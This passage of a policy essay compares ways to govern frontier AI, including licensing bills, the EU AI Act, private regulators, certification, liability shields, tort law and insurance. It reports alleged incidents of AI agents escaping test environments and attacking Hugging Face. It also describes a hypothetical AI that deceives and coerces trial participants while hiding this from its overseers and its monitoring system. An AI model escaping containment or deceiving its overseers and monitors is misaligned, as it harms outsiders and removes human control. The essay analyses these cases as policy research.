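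Independent verification organisations are private bodies that the government approves to check developers. The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have required large developers to retain a licensed one, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and developers would normally pay the verifiers they retain. Government evaluators normally draw public salaries. The SAFE AI Act would therefore shift the most power to the public but perhaps also the most cost, which is hard to reconcile with the view that those who create a risk should pay to control it. Drug makers pay the FDA fees that fund much of its reviewing, and Congress could charge AI developers similar fees.

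The FRONTIER Act looks like the least strict of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards, although it allows the government to block a model. Without a published standard, however, a company cannot easily tell in advance which model an official will stop. The SAFE AI Act would intervene more but should be more predictable, because a developer could test a model against the government's standards before submitting it.

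The SAFE AI Act would also apply earlier in development than the other two bills. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, which matters because several of the 2026 incidents began inside companies. The bill would let CAISI require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. They call it the strongest of the three bills but criticize its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

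The power to block a release would not be entirely new in practice. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, say the administration has already used export-control law as a "kill switch" in a case involving Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. They describe its approach as a secretive, ad hoc licensing system. Hashim and colleagues also think the MONITOR Act would formalize what the administration already does. If that is right, officials would still sometimes intervene in releases even if these bills were rejected, but they would have no published criteria for doing so.

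### The European Union's AI Act

The EU has gone further than Congress. Its AI Act became law in 2024, and since 2 August 2025 it has imposed duties on companies that offer new general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Most must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Companies have heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations to have. They must notify the European Commission, test the models (including by attacking them), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

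A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories write a safety framework, report on each model to the Commission's AI Office and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. They still propose their own criteria for acceptable risk.

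The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a provider that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with $1 million in California.

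In Europe, developers do the testing and pay for it, and a public authority can overrule them. But the act does not make them wait for approval before release, and the Commission's power to withdraw a model is of little use once its weights are on the internet. Four months is too short to judge how firmly the Commission will use its powers. The amendments it proposed in November 2025, known as the digital omnibus, mainly concerned other parts of the act. They would, for example, delay the rules for high-risk uses like hiring and credit scoring.

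### Regulating the company or the model

Rules can apply to models above a threshold of computing operations, or to companies above a threshold of revenue or research spending. Rules for models suit decisions about release, because the regulator has to judge whether a particular system is safe enough. They work less well for a company's security, its internal use of unfinished models or its treatment of employees who raise concerns, since these aren't specific to a single model. They also require someone to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for clear thresholds on this, since developers revise their models constantly.

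Rules for companies avoid that problem but can miss a dangerous model from a small firm. Under Anthropic's thresholds, a start-up with $100 million in revenue and a $300 million research budget would have no obligations, whatever its model could do. Most of the proposals combine the two approaches. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version of the act starts with models trained on more than 10^26 operations, then places their developers in tiers based on what they and their affiliates spent on AI over three years.

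A mix of rules for companies and rules for models seems right. The company is the better target for rules on security, reporting and internal testing. Release rules should depend on what the model can do, and should cover a small developer if its model is dangerous enough.

### Delay, large firms and outdated rules

The most common objection to a regulator with this power is delay. A slow regulator holds back useful products, including some that improve safety, such as models that help defenders find and patch software flaws. Beier and MacCarthy would require a license based on an independent audit, but would treat the audit as approved if the regulator did not act within a set time. They borrow this from American merger law, under which companies notify the government of a large deal, wait, and go ahead if officials do nothing.

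Automatic approval after a deadline would keep officials from stalling, but it would leave the public bearing the risk when an agency has too few staff. Merger officials can still sue after the waiting period ends, and an AI regulator could keep a similar power to withdraw a model it had failed to review in time. That power would not help once a developer had published a model's weights, so automatic approval would be a mistake for models whose developers plan to publish them. A regulator could also reduce the harm from delay by letting hospitals and software companies use a model defensively while the wider review continued.

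Regulation could also entrench the largest firms, which can afford lawyers and evaluators when a start-up cannot, so it is reasonable to be suspicious when large developers ask for rules. The spending and revenue thresholds largely address this concern for very small firms, but they create the gap described above. They do less for a company just above the thresholds, which would face nearly the same duties as a competitor many times its size. Public funding to evaluate smaller developers' models would help without exempting dangerous ones.

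The best-supported objection is that rules date quickly. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and European legislators then "scrambled to modify" it to cover generative models, in the words of CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Beier and MacCarthy call computing thresholds like the EU's arbitrary. But the Commission can change the threshold and can designate a model below it on other grounds. Under Anthropic's proposal, an agency would review its thresholds every year. Both arrangements put the broad duty in a statute and leave the details to officials, who can revise them faster than a legislature can.

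It is unclear whether officials could revise safety rules fast enough. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, doubts that any fixed set of rules will work. In a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces, he argues for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who answer for real-world results. He mostly objects to the government writing detailed tests, and a public authority could let private verifiers devise those while keeping the final decision on release.

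## The case for private regulators under public supervision

Freedman's competing verifiers are one way to put a private body between AI developers and the state. In a regulatory market, the government licenses several private regulators and developers buy oversight from one of them. The main alternative is supervised self-regulation, in which the industry pays for a single body that writes and enforces binding rules, and a government agency can overrule that body. Supporters of each design want the government to stay in charge without employing officials who understand frontier models as well as the people who build them.

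### How supervised self-regulation would work

Most proposals for such regulators copy FINRA, which stockbroking firms have to join to trade in the United States. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them and can fine or expel them. A public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, reviews FINRA's rules and hears appeals. Mark Thomas, then a law student at Harvard, proposed a similar body for AI in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (April 2026). He worked out the details in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (July 2026).

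Congress would require every American company with a model trained on at least 10^26 computing operations to join the private body. It would also turn part of CAISI into a supervising agency within the Commerce Department. Independent members would have a narrow majority on the private body's board, and the developers would elect the rest. The money would come from a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers.

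The body's technical staff would draft rules, which would take effect only after both the board and the supervisor had approved them. The supervisor could ask for a rule on a particular danger by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. Thomas relies on this threat because it would otherwise be in the members' interest to write one minimal set of rules and stop there.

A separate enforcement staff would inspect developers and make sure that their models pass safety tests, even models meant only for internal use. If a new model scored above a set limit on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, the developer would have to run further tests and submit the results. If those results were poor, it would have to add safeguards or hold the model back. A developer that released the model anyway could face a fine or suspension of the model. It could appeal to the board, then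 to the supervisor and finally to a federal court.

Thomas's April version gave each developer a seat on the regulator's board and funded the regulator from developers' fees. Elected seats and a levy on computing power both make it harder for one large developer to threaten the regulator.

### Google's, Hassabis's and the Treasury's versions

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. A month later, in July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google's AI laboratory, set out a stricter plan in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

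| | Thomas (July version) | Google's FARO | Hassabis's standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who founds it | Congress | Federal policymakers | The US government |
| Who pays | Providers of computing power | Industry | Mostly industry |
| Who sits on the board | A majority of independents, plus members whom developers elect | Independent directors and industry representatives | Independent technical experts and open-source representatives, among others |
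| Who writes the rules | Its staff and board | The FARO, with federal experts | The body, consulting developers at first |
| Who can overrule it | A new supervisor in the Commerce Department | An agency such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy | A federal overseer, not yet chosen |
| What happens before release | The model must pass safety tests | The developer attests that it followed its own framework | A voluntary review of up to 30 days, later a compulsory test |
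| What sanction it has | Extra testing and monitoring; the supervisor handles suspensions and large fines | Power to enforce standards, but no stated penalties | No access to the US market, once the test is compulsory |

Under Google's plan, each developer would publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it had followed the framework. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had kept to its framework and applied appropriate testing standards. The FARO would meanwhile develop its own technical standards, and could then require substantive audits of the models themselves.

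Hassabis's proposed standards body would organize the testing from the start, with federal agencies and the national laboratories. It would eventually write its own tests and keep them secret from developers, who could otherwise train their models to pass them. It could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis wanted the body working before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

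The Trump administration considered something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to a Bloomberg story that Claims Journal (2026) reprinted. Officials then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organization, but the order stalled in August (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). The September accord did not create such a body.

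The SEC would be an odd choice of supervisor. As Thomas points out, it has more experience than any other agency in overseeing private regulators, but it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon. He thinks a full version of this system needs legislation. Until Congress acts, he suggests, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act and make compliance a condition of selling to the government.

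### Pay, speed and shared rules

A private body could pay AI engineers much more than the government does. Thomas estimates that a good one costs roughly $1 million a year, so CAISI's $15 million appropriation would cover only about fifteen. Congress could let a public agency pay such salaries and charge the industry for them, but Thomas says Congress has never given a direct regulator that freedom, though it has repeatedly given it to self-regulatory bodies. Charging industry fees does not by itself require a private body, since the FDA already does it.

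A private regulator could probably also change its rules faster. FINRA's minor changes take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Major revisions often take a few months. The body Hassabis proposes would update its tests about once a quarter at first. Thomas's July version may be slower because the supervisor has to approve every new rule, partly to satisfy constitutional limits on private lawmaking.

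Developers would lend engineers to the committees that draft the rules. This partly answers the Hayekian argument for developer control, since the engineers who know a model best could help design the tests for it. Google adds that the FARO's staff could hold security clearances, which would let them compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons. Thomas would also have each developer appoint safety officers. These officers might need a license from the private body to sign off on an evaluation, so anyone who approved a misleading one would risk their career as well as their job.

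Perhaps the greatest advantage is that compulsory membership would bind rival developers to the same rules. Competitors who agree to delay their products risk breaking antitrust law. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, an article from George Washington University Law School, treats antitrust law as the central legal limit on self-regulation. A statute could exempt safety rules that a public agency has approved. Hassabis's coordinated slowdown would be legally dangerous without such an exemption.

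Foreign competitors are harder to regulate. Thomas would make them follow the rules without giving them a vote on those rules, and would bar American cloud companies from hosting a foreign model until it had passed the tests. For models with published weights, the supervisor would keep a register of those it had cleared at public expense. He concedes that a determined individual could still use unregistered ones.

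Thomas's last argument is that a private regulator would be less exposed to political control. The president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, but could not remove the board of a private non-profit. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, also prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. This protection is only partial, because the public supervisor in Thomas's proposal would still answer to the president and could reject the board's rules.

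### Capture and weak rules

Developers who help write the rules may write lenient ones. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, whereas Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen, each with outsized political influence. *Financial Crises Teach Us* (Steele, 2026) argues from the history of financial regulation that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Thomas's design partly addresses this objection, because the public supervisor could enforce the rules itself if the private body failed to.

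Thomas's way of choosing the independent board members is less reassuring. A candidate would need support from a majority of the industry members and a majority of the sitting independents. He wants independents whom developers respect, but this rule would also let developers reject anyone they expected to be strict. The supervisor could veto a candidate but could not appoint one. It would be safer to let the independent members fill those seats themselves, subject to the supervisor's veto.

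A more immediate problem with Google's plan is that, until the FARO has its own standards, auditors would check each developer against rules the developer wrote, as in Illinois. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards only when a model can guide a novice through every step of making a pathogen. A model that could help with all but one step would not require those safeguards. Its developer could release it without them, truthfully attest to having followed the framework, and pass the audit.

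The auditors might not see much either. They would work from a predefined set of documents, such as model cards (the summaries that developers publish with their models), and a developer could leave a worrying result out of those. It could also fix problems, or present a plan to fix them, before the auditor finalized the report. The report would go to the FARO in confidence, so outsiders could not tell a developer with strict rules from one with lax rules.

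Google has reasonable grounds for each of these choices. A report that explains how to get around a model's safeguards would help attackers, and there are no agreed standards yet for a substantive audit. Giving a company time to correct a problem is a good way to get it corrected. But the details can stay secret even when the conclusions are published. Anthropic's June framework would have evaluators publish their conclusions. A FARO report could likewise record the original problem next to the correction, which would show readers which companies keep making the same mistake.

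Google also sets no date for moving to substantive audits, saying only that the FARO "could" require them in the longer term. Congress could use Thomas's remedy and have the supervising agency write the standards if the FARO has not produced any within, say, two years.

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that governments lack the technical skill to write good rules for AI, while industry standards bodies lack the democratic authority to decide how much harm is acceptable. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who was advising OpenAI at the time, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. Their scheme would separate the two tasks:

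1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods achieve this outcome.
3. Each company must hire one of them. The private regulator sets detailed requirements, monitors the company and can fine it.
4. The government audits the results, and suspends or revokes the license of a regulator whose clients fall short.

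Companies could switch regulators, so regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. In theory they could not compete by being lenient, because all would have to achieve the same outcome. Hadfield and Clark hope that the prospect of profit would draw investment into new methods of oversight, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions. They do not expect government engineers to invent these methods.

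The scheme suits self-driving cars better than frontier models. Officials can compare accident rates among different regulators' clients, but they cannot wait for an engineered epidemic before judging whether a regulator is doing its job. For catastrophic risks, the government would have to define the outcome by what a model can do in tests. Thomas argues that it would then need to develop and run its own tests to check the private regulators' results, which would duplicate their work. Spot checks would cost less than testing every model twice, but the government would still need much of the expertise it had hoped to do without.

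There are also only about five frontier developers. Hadfield and Clark say that a government would find it easier to watch five or ten private regulators than 1,000 companies, but with so few developers, it might have as many regulators to watch as companies. They acknowledge that two or three companies could hardly sustain a competitive market, but five would not be much better. If three regulators shared five developers, losing one client could cost a regulator half its income.

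### Opt-in certification in Connecticut and California

Hadfield and Clark would require companies to buy oversight, whereas Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would make it voluntary and reward developers that join. Dean Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the non-profit that Freedman leads. Fathom later turned the idea into model legislation.

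Under Ball's plan, a legislature would create a commission to license private certifiers. Each certifier would publish safety and security standards and audit its clients every year. A developer that passed would receive a shield against tort claims, which are lawsuits over wrongful harm, when someone else caused the harm by misusing its model. The certifier could withdraw the shield from a developer that broke the standards, and the commission could revoke the license of a negligent certifier.

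Ball's plan also changes who decides how much risk is acceptable. Hadfield and Clark leave that to the government. Ball's commission would lack broad power to make rules and would mainly judge whether certifiers are technically competent, so the certifiers would decide how much risk to accept. Fathom's current design returns the decision to the government, which would set the safety outcomes that independent verification organisations (IVOs) check developers against. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* criticises OpenAI's June proposal for having CAISI set only the audit methods, since a method of measuring risk does not determine how much risk is acceptable.

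States have begun to try the idea. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have given developers legal protection if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state. It failed this session, according to LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Connecticut passed a more cautious version in the spring of 2026. In a multi-year pilot, the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs, whose certification will help a company in court but won't fully protect it. Virginia has told a state commission to study the model.

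A voluntary scheme binds only the developers that join it. A developer that expects to fail can stay out and keep its ordinary legal position, and Thomas criticized SB 813 for this. The federal FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by requiring the largest developers to retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO).

### Choosing and paying the certifier

LawAI, a research institute, objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. A certifier that delays a profitable model may lose the client to a more lenient one. An article in Tech Policy Press noted that many of the organisations that now assess AI models are small, which makes them more likely to depend on one developer's money.

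Ball's proposal tries to prevent a race towards the most lenient certifier. If the commission revoked a certifier's license, every developer it had certified would lose the shield, including those that had done nothing wrong. Careful developers would have a reason to avoid a lax certifier. But the penalty comes after something has gone wrong, and a commission might hesitate to use it if two or three of the largest developers would lose their protection at once. Ball also suggests making certifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many come from the industry. These rules would reduce personal conflicts of interest, but the certifier would still depend on its clients' fees.

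Taking both the choice of verifier and control over its pay away from the developer would be more effective. The government could assign verifiers at random, as Anthropic suggests. Developers could pay into a common pool, and the government could use it to pay each verifier regardless of its findings. Thomas's levy on computing power would work in much the same way. Pollution auditors in India reported more honestly under a similar arrangement.

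But random assignment would remove the market pressure that Hadfield and Clark wanted, because verifiers have no reason to compete for developers who cannot choose between them. Verifiers would have to compete for the government's approval instead. That could work if the government can tell good verifiers from bad ones. Officials might give each verifier a model with a hidden flaw, see which of them find it, and send those more work. Hadfield and Clark propose a test of this kind for private regulators of drones, in which officials would try to break into the software that the regulator was supposed to have secured.

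LawAI prefers mandatory insurance, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money.

### What a liability shield buys

A legislature that offers developers a liability shield for joining a voluntary scheme is giving up legal claims that belong to other people. Suppose an attacker uses a certified model to plan the release of a toxin in a railway station. Under Ball's full shield, the injured could sue the attacker, who would probably have little money. They could sue the developer only if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, not for ordinary carelessness.

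The shield would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, such as when a model gets out of a test environment and attacks outsiders. OpenAI could therefore probably still have been sued over the break-in at Hugging Face. The shield also would not block claims under consumer-protection and civil rights statutes.

Ball thinks the exchange is worthwhile because lawsuits are a bad way to govern the misuse of a general technology. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. Without a liability shield, he argues, judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first safety standards, and the peculiar facts of individual cases would shape those standards. A certified developer would know its legal obligations in advance.

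Legal certainty is a benefit, but the comparison with telephones is weak. Unlike a phone company, a frontier developer can train its model to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, and can test whether the training worked. A full shield would also weaken the developer's reason to do more than the certificate requires, because an extra safeguard would save it little in damages.

Ball offers some milder versions. The full shield could cover only harms below a certain size (his example is $500 million in property damage). Or certification could create a rebuttable presumption: a court would assume the developer had taken reasonable care, but victims could still win by proving otherwise. Fathom now proposes a presumption, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*. A presumption would keep much of the legal clarity and leave victims with a claim,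 but Ball warns that some developers might then not join.

A legislature could also replace the compensation that victims would lose. Ball cites estimates that only about half of the compensation in tort cases reaches victims, compared with about 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. Certified developers could pay into a similar fund for people harmed by misuse of their models. Developers would still have predictable costs, and victims would be compensated without having to prove negligence.

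If the law makes certification compulsory, as Hadfield and Clark and the FRONTIER Act propose, the government doesn't need to offer a liability shield to get anyone to participate. The only remaining argument for the shield is that courts would handle these cases badly.

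## The case for courts and insurers

If courts can handle these cases well, a much simpler arrangement is possible. Developers could release what they liked without a license or approval, but they would have to pay for any harm they caused, with courts deciding liability and damages afterwards.

Liability would supply the price missing from the Hayekian case for developer control, without requiring officials to work out in advance which safeguards a developer needs. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil adds that regulators are good at making companies adopt established safety practices but poor at making them look for new ones. New practices are needed because nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable AI system reliably safe.

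The legal scholar Guido Calabresi worked out much of the theory in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, even if that party was not morally at fault. Suppose criminals can trick an AI agent into emptying bank accounts. Suppose also that the developer could prevent the losses with $1 million of extra training, the bank would need $5 million of new checks, and the account holders could protect themselves only by giving up online banking. If the developer has to pay for the thefts, it will spend the $1 million. If the bank had carelessly given the agent too many permissions, the bank might have been able to prevent the losses more cheaply than the developer.

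Developers now often use contracts to limit their liability. OpenAI's standard terms cap what it owes a business customer at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). But such a clause does not bind people who never dealt with the company, so tort law matters most for them.

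### Negligence, strict liability and punitive damages

An American court would usually start from negligence. Like everyone else, AI developers already have a duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). The victim has to prove that the developer was careless and that this caused the harm. The paper gives the example of a company whose researchers ask a model to write a computer worm during a test. If the worm escapes and damages millions of machines, the company may be liable for failing to contain it.

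Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts already apply this rule to a few "abnormally dangerous" activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. He would treat frontier AI the same way. Courts rarely add to the list, so a legislature would probably have to add frontier AI.

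Under strict liability, a jury doesn't have to decide how much testing was enough. Developers also have a reason to invent new safeguards, because they can't escape liability by showing that they used the established ones, as they usually can under negligence. The main objection is that strict liability would duplicate insurance coverage and raise the total cost of insurance. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that this could leave the people it was meant to protect worse off unless the gain in safety was large. This worry is reasonable for everyday accidents but less persuasive for catastrophes, since ordinary insurance would cover little of the loss anyway.

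Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, usually because the defendant was malicious or reckless. Economists also see them as a way to make up for injuries that a company never pays for. If a company pays for only one in four of the injuries it causes, compensation alone gives it too little financial reason to be careful, and a total award of four times the harm would correct that.

### How voluntary standards become legal duties

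Courts have to decide what "reasonable care" means for a technology this new, and they often look at what the rest of the industry does. If a developer ignored a safety practice that its competitors follow, a court will usually treat this as strong evidence of negligence. Breaking a safety statute counts against a defendant in the same way. The state laws on frontier AI give victims no new right to sue, but a victim with an ordinary negligence claim might be able to use a violation as evidence.

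Following the industry's customs is not a complete defense to negligence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that lost its cargo because it had no working radio to receive weather reports. Although most tugs had none either, the court found the owner negligent because a radio cost very little compared with the cargo.

Voluntary commitments can therefore gain legal force without new legislation. The White House accord has no penalties, but if most of its signatories adopt the controls it describes, a victim's lawyer could use them to show what a careful developer does. NIST's voluntary guidance could serve the same purpose. That possibility also gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague, since a precise safety framework is good evidence against a company that breaks it. The tugboat rule helps counter that incentive,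 because a court can find that the whole industry's practice is too weak.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The most important current case began on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped, and that it broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it tested models under strict control. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80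 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. These theories let the state act even though the attack did limited damage. He did not bring a negligence claim. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the alleged violations.

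He also asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two would owe $400,000 in total, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of customers misled. But the order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter most.

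OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). In a negligence case, the tugboat rule would count against that reply. The company also pointed to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. The court had not ruled by early December, so the complaint's claims remain allegations.

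If Bonta wins, a judge could set security rules for an AI laboratory, which is much closer to regulation than to compensation for past harm. *For All Issues So Triable* makes a similar point about *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which the parents of a teenager who died by suicide asked the court to order measures including mandatory age verification. A judge who grants such an order hears mainly from the two sides, while a regulator can consult everyone a rule would affect. But the judge can act now, and litigation can force a company to produce evidence. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

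Florida's case may do more to settle how tort law applies to AI. Its attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT in June 2026, with claims including negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

### Proof and delay

Hugging Face knows who attacked it because OpenAI admitted to the attack, but many victims of AI would not know who was responsible. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, if a criminal steals a woman's bank password with an AI system's help, she may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. An attacker who makes a pathogen might have consulted three models and a textbook. A law requiring developers to keep records of dangerous requests would help courts trace some of these harms, but nobody could trace the use of a downloaded model.

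Liability would not cover some harms even with perfect records. Weil gives the example of a company that publishes a model's weights, and Chinese developers learn enough from them to catch up. Another company then hurries to stay ahead, takes less care and causes an accident. No court would hold the first company liable for the accident.

Lawsuits are also slow. Litigation over the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island did not end until 2003. Most tort claims settle before judgment, so courts get few chances to say what AI developers must do. Weil replies that companies respond to the liability they expect, well before any verdict, and that a legislature could make the rules clear in advance. He is right on the first point, but the second gives up one advantage of relying on courts, which is not having to wait for a legislature.

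### Harms larger than the company

A more basic difficulty is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Economists call a company judgment-proof to the extent that the harm it might cause exceeds its ability to pay. The following numbers are illustrative:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Harm if the catastrophe happens | $1 trillion |
| Chance that it happens | 0.1% |
| Expected harm to everyone (0.1% of $1 trillion) | $1 billion |
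| Everything the developer owns | $100 billion |
| Developer's expected loss (0.1% of $100 billion) | $100 million |

Removing this risk would be worth up to $1 billion. The developer, if it cares only about money, will spend no more than $100 million. It would refuse to pay $300 million for a safeguard that eliminated the danger, even though the safeguard would be worth more than three times its price. A catastrophe ten times worse would not change its decision, because the smaller one would already bankrupt it. A start-up with $1 billion in assets would spend at most $1 million.

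The people who run these companies presumably want to avoid causing a catastrophe, regardless of what they would have to pay. But the case for liability was that it works without relying on good intentions, and in this example about 90% of the financial incentive to prevent the largest harms is missing.

### Paying for near misses

Weil proposes that when an AI system causes a modest harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused an enormous one, courts should add punitive damages for the larger risk.

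He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human overseers and from the AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million in ordinary damages. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe averaging $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is 0.2% of $1 trillion, or $2 billion, so each of the hundred participants receives another $20 million.

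Near-miss awards close the gap only if dangerous systems give warnings often enough. The developer with $100 billion already expects to lose $100 million, so the awards must add the other $900 million in expected costs. If there is a 10% chance of a near miss that leads to a judgment, an award of $9 billion is enough, and the developer can pay it. If the chance is only 0.5%, the award would have to be $180 billion, which the developer could not pay. By the same reasoning, the $2 billion in the clinical trial would be too low if only some dangerous systems gave a warning first.

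Weil accepts that his method fails if warnings are unlikely. He also accepts, in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, that developers might learn to eliminate the warnings without doing much about the catastrophic risk. For example, a company could train its models to avoid the small deceptions that lead to lawsuits, but leave a rarer, more serious kind untouched. He would therefore base damages on how closely the harm in court is related to the catastrophe.

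American law would have to change too. The $20 million award is 200 times each participant's compensation, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. A legislature could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but it could not override the constitutional limit. The Court has sometimes considered potential harm, which helps Weil, though probably not enough to justify an award this large.

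Juries would also have to estimate the probability of an event that has never occurred. If one expert says 0.2% and another says 0.02%, the award would be $2 billion or $200 million, depending on which expert the jury believes. Weil answers that any regulator has to make the same estimate, if only implicitly, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. The first claim is only partly true. An official can order a company to disconnect its test machines from the internet without choosing between those two figures, because the precaution is worth its cost at either probability.

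The Hugging Face attack is close to the kind of case Weil had in mind, since it did modest damage in an alarming way. Under his formula, a jury that thought the test had a 0.01% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm would add $100 million to the damages. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power to build defenses for the wider community, and CSIS reports that OpenAI had not agreed.

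### What compulsory insurance changes

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. A developer would pay for risk through its premium as soon as it deployed a model, even if its executives were sure that nothing would go wrong. Victims could collect from the policy if the company failed. The insurer, with its own money at stake, would have reason to inspect the model and charge less for a safer one. Weil and Arnold stress in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that insurance has these effects only if courts can make developers pay for harm.

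Insurance raises the limit on what victims can collect but does not remove it. If the developer in the example bought a $50 billion policy, victims could recover $150 billion. The expected payment would rise from $100 million to $150 million, still far short of $1 billion.

No insurer sells a policy of that size. According to CSIS, OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in 2025, and specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million. In the example, an insurer with a $300 million policy would have an expected loss of only $300,000 from the catastrophe, well below Thomas's estimate of what one good AI engineer costs for a year. The insurer would therefore have little reason to look for the catastrophic risk, though it would inspect carefully for smaller, more frequent harms.

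Insurers have good reasons to be cautious about AI. They cannot easily see how a customer uses it, and they have little history on which to base prices. A flaw in one popular model could also produce thousands of claims at once, so insurers could not spread the risk over unrelated accidents as they usually do. State commissioners have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from corporate policies. A legislature that required $50 billion of coverage today would in effect ban frontier AI, while a $50 million requirement would hardly affect the largest developers.

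The AI insurance market may grow. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars cited by CSIS, expect it to develop as cyber insurance did. But cyber insurance is a discouraging model for safety. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that cyber insurers had competed more on price and breadth of coverage than on making customers secure, and had routinely reimbursed ransoms. CSIS thinks independent verification would let AI insurers do better. Fathom, which promotes such verification, sponsored the CSIS report, but the reasoning is sound because an insurer cannot reward precautions it cannot observe. The startup AIUC already requires certification for coverage, with outside tests every quarter.

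A strict insurance mandate would also make the insurer a kind of licensing authority. If no insurer would cover a model, the developer could not deploy it unless investors put up enough money to cover the risk. Weil admits that this would partly be advance regulation. The insurer would base its decision on its own possible losses, which are much smaller than the public's.

### Steam boilers

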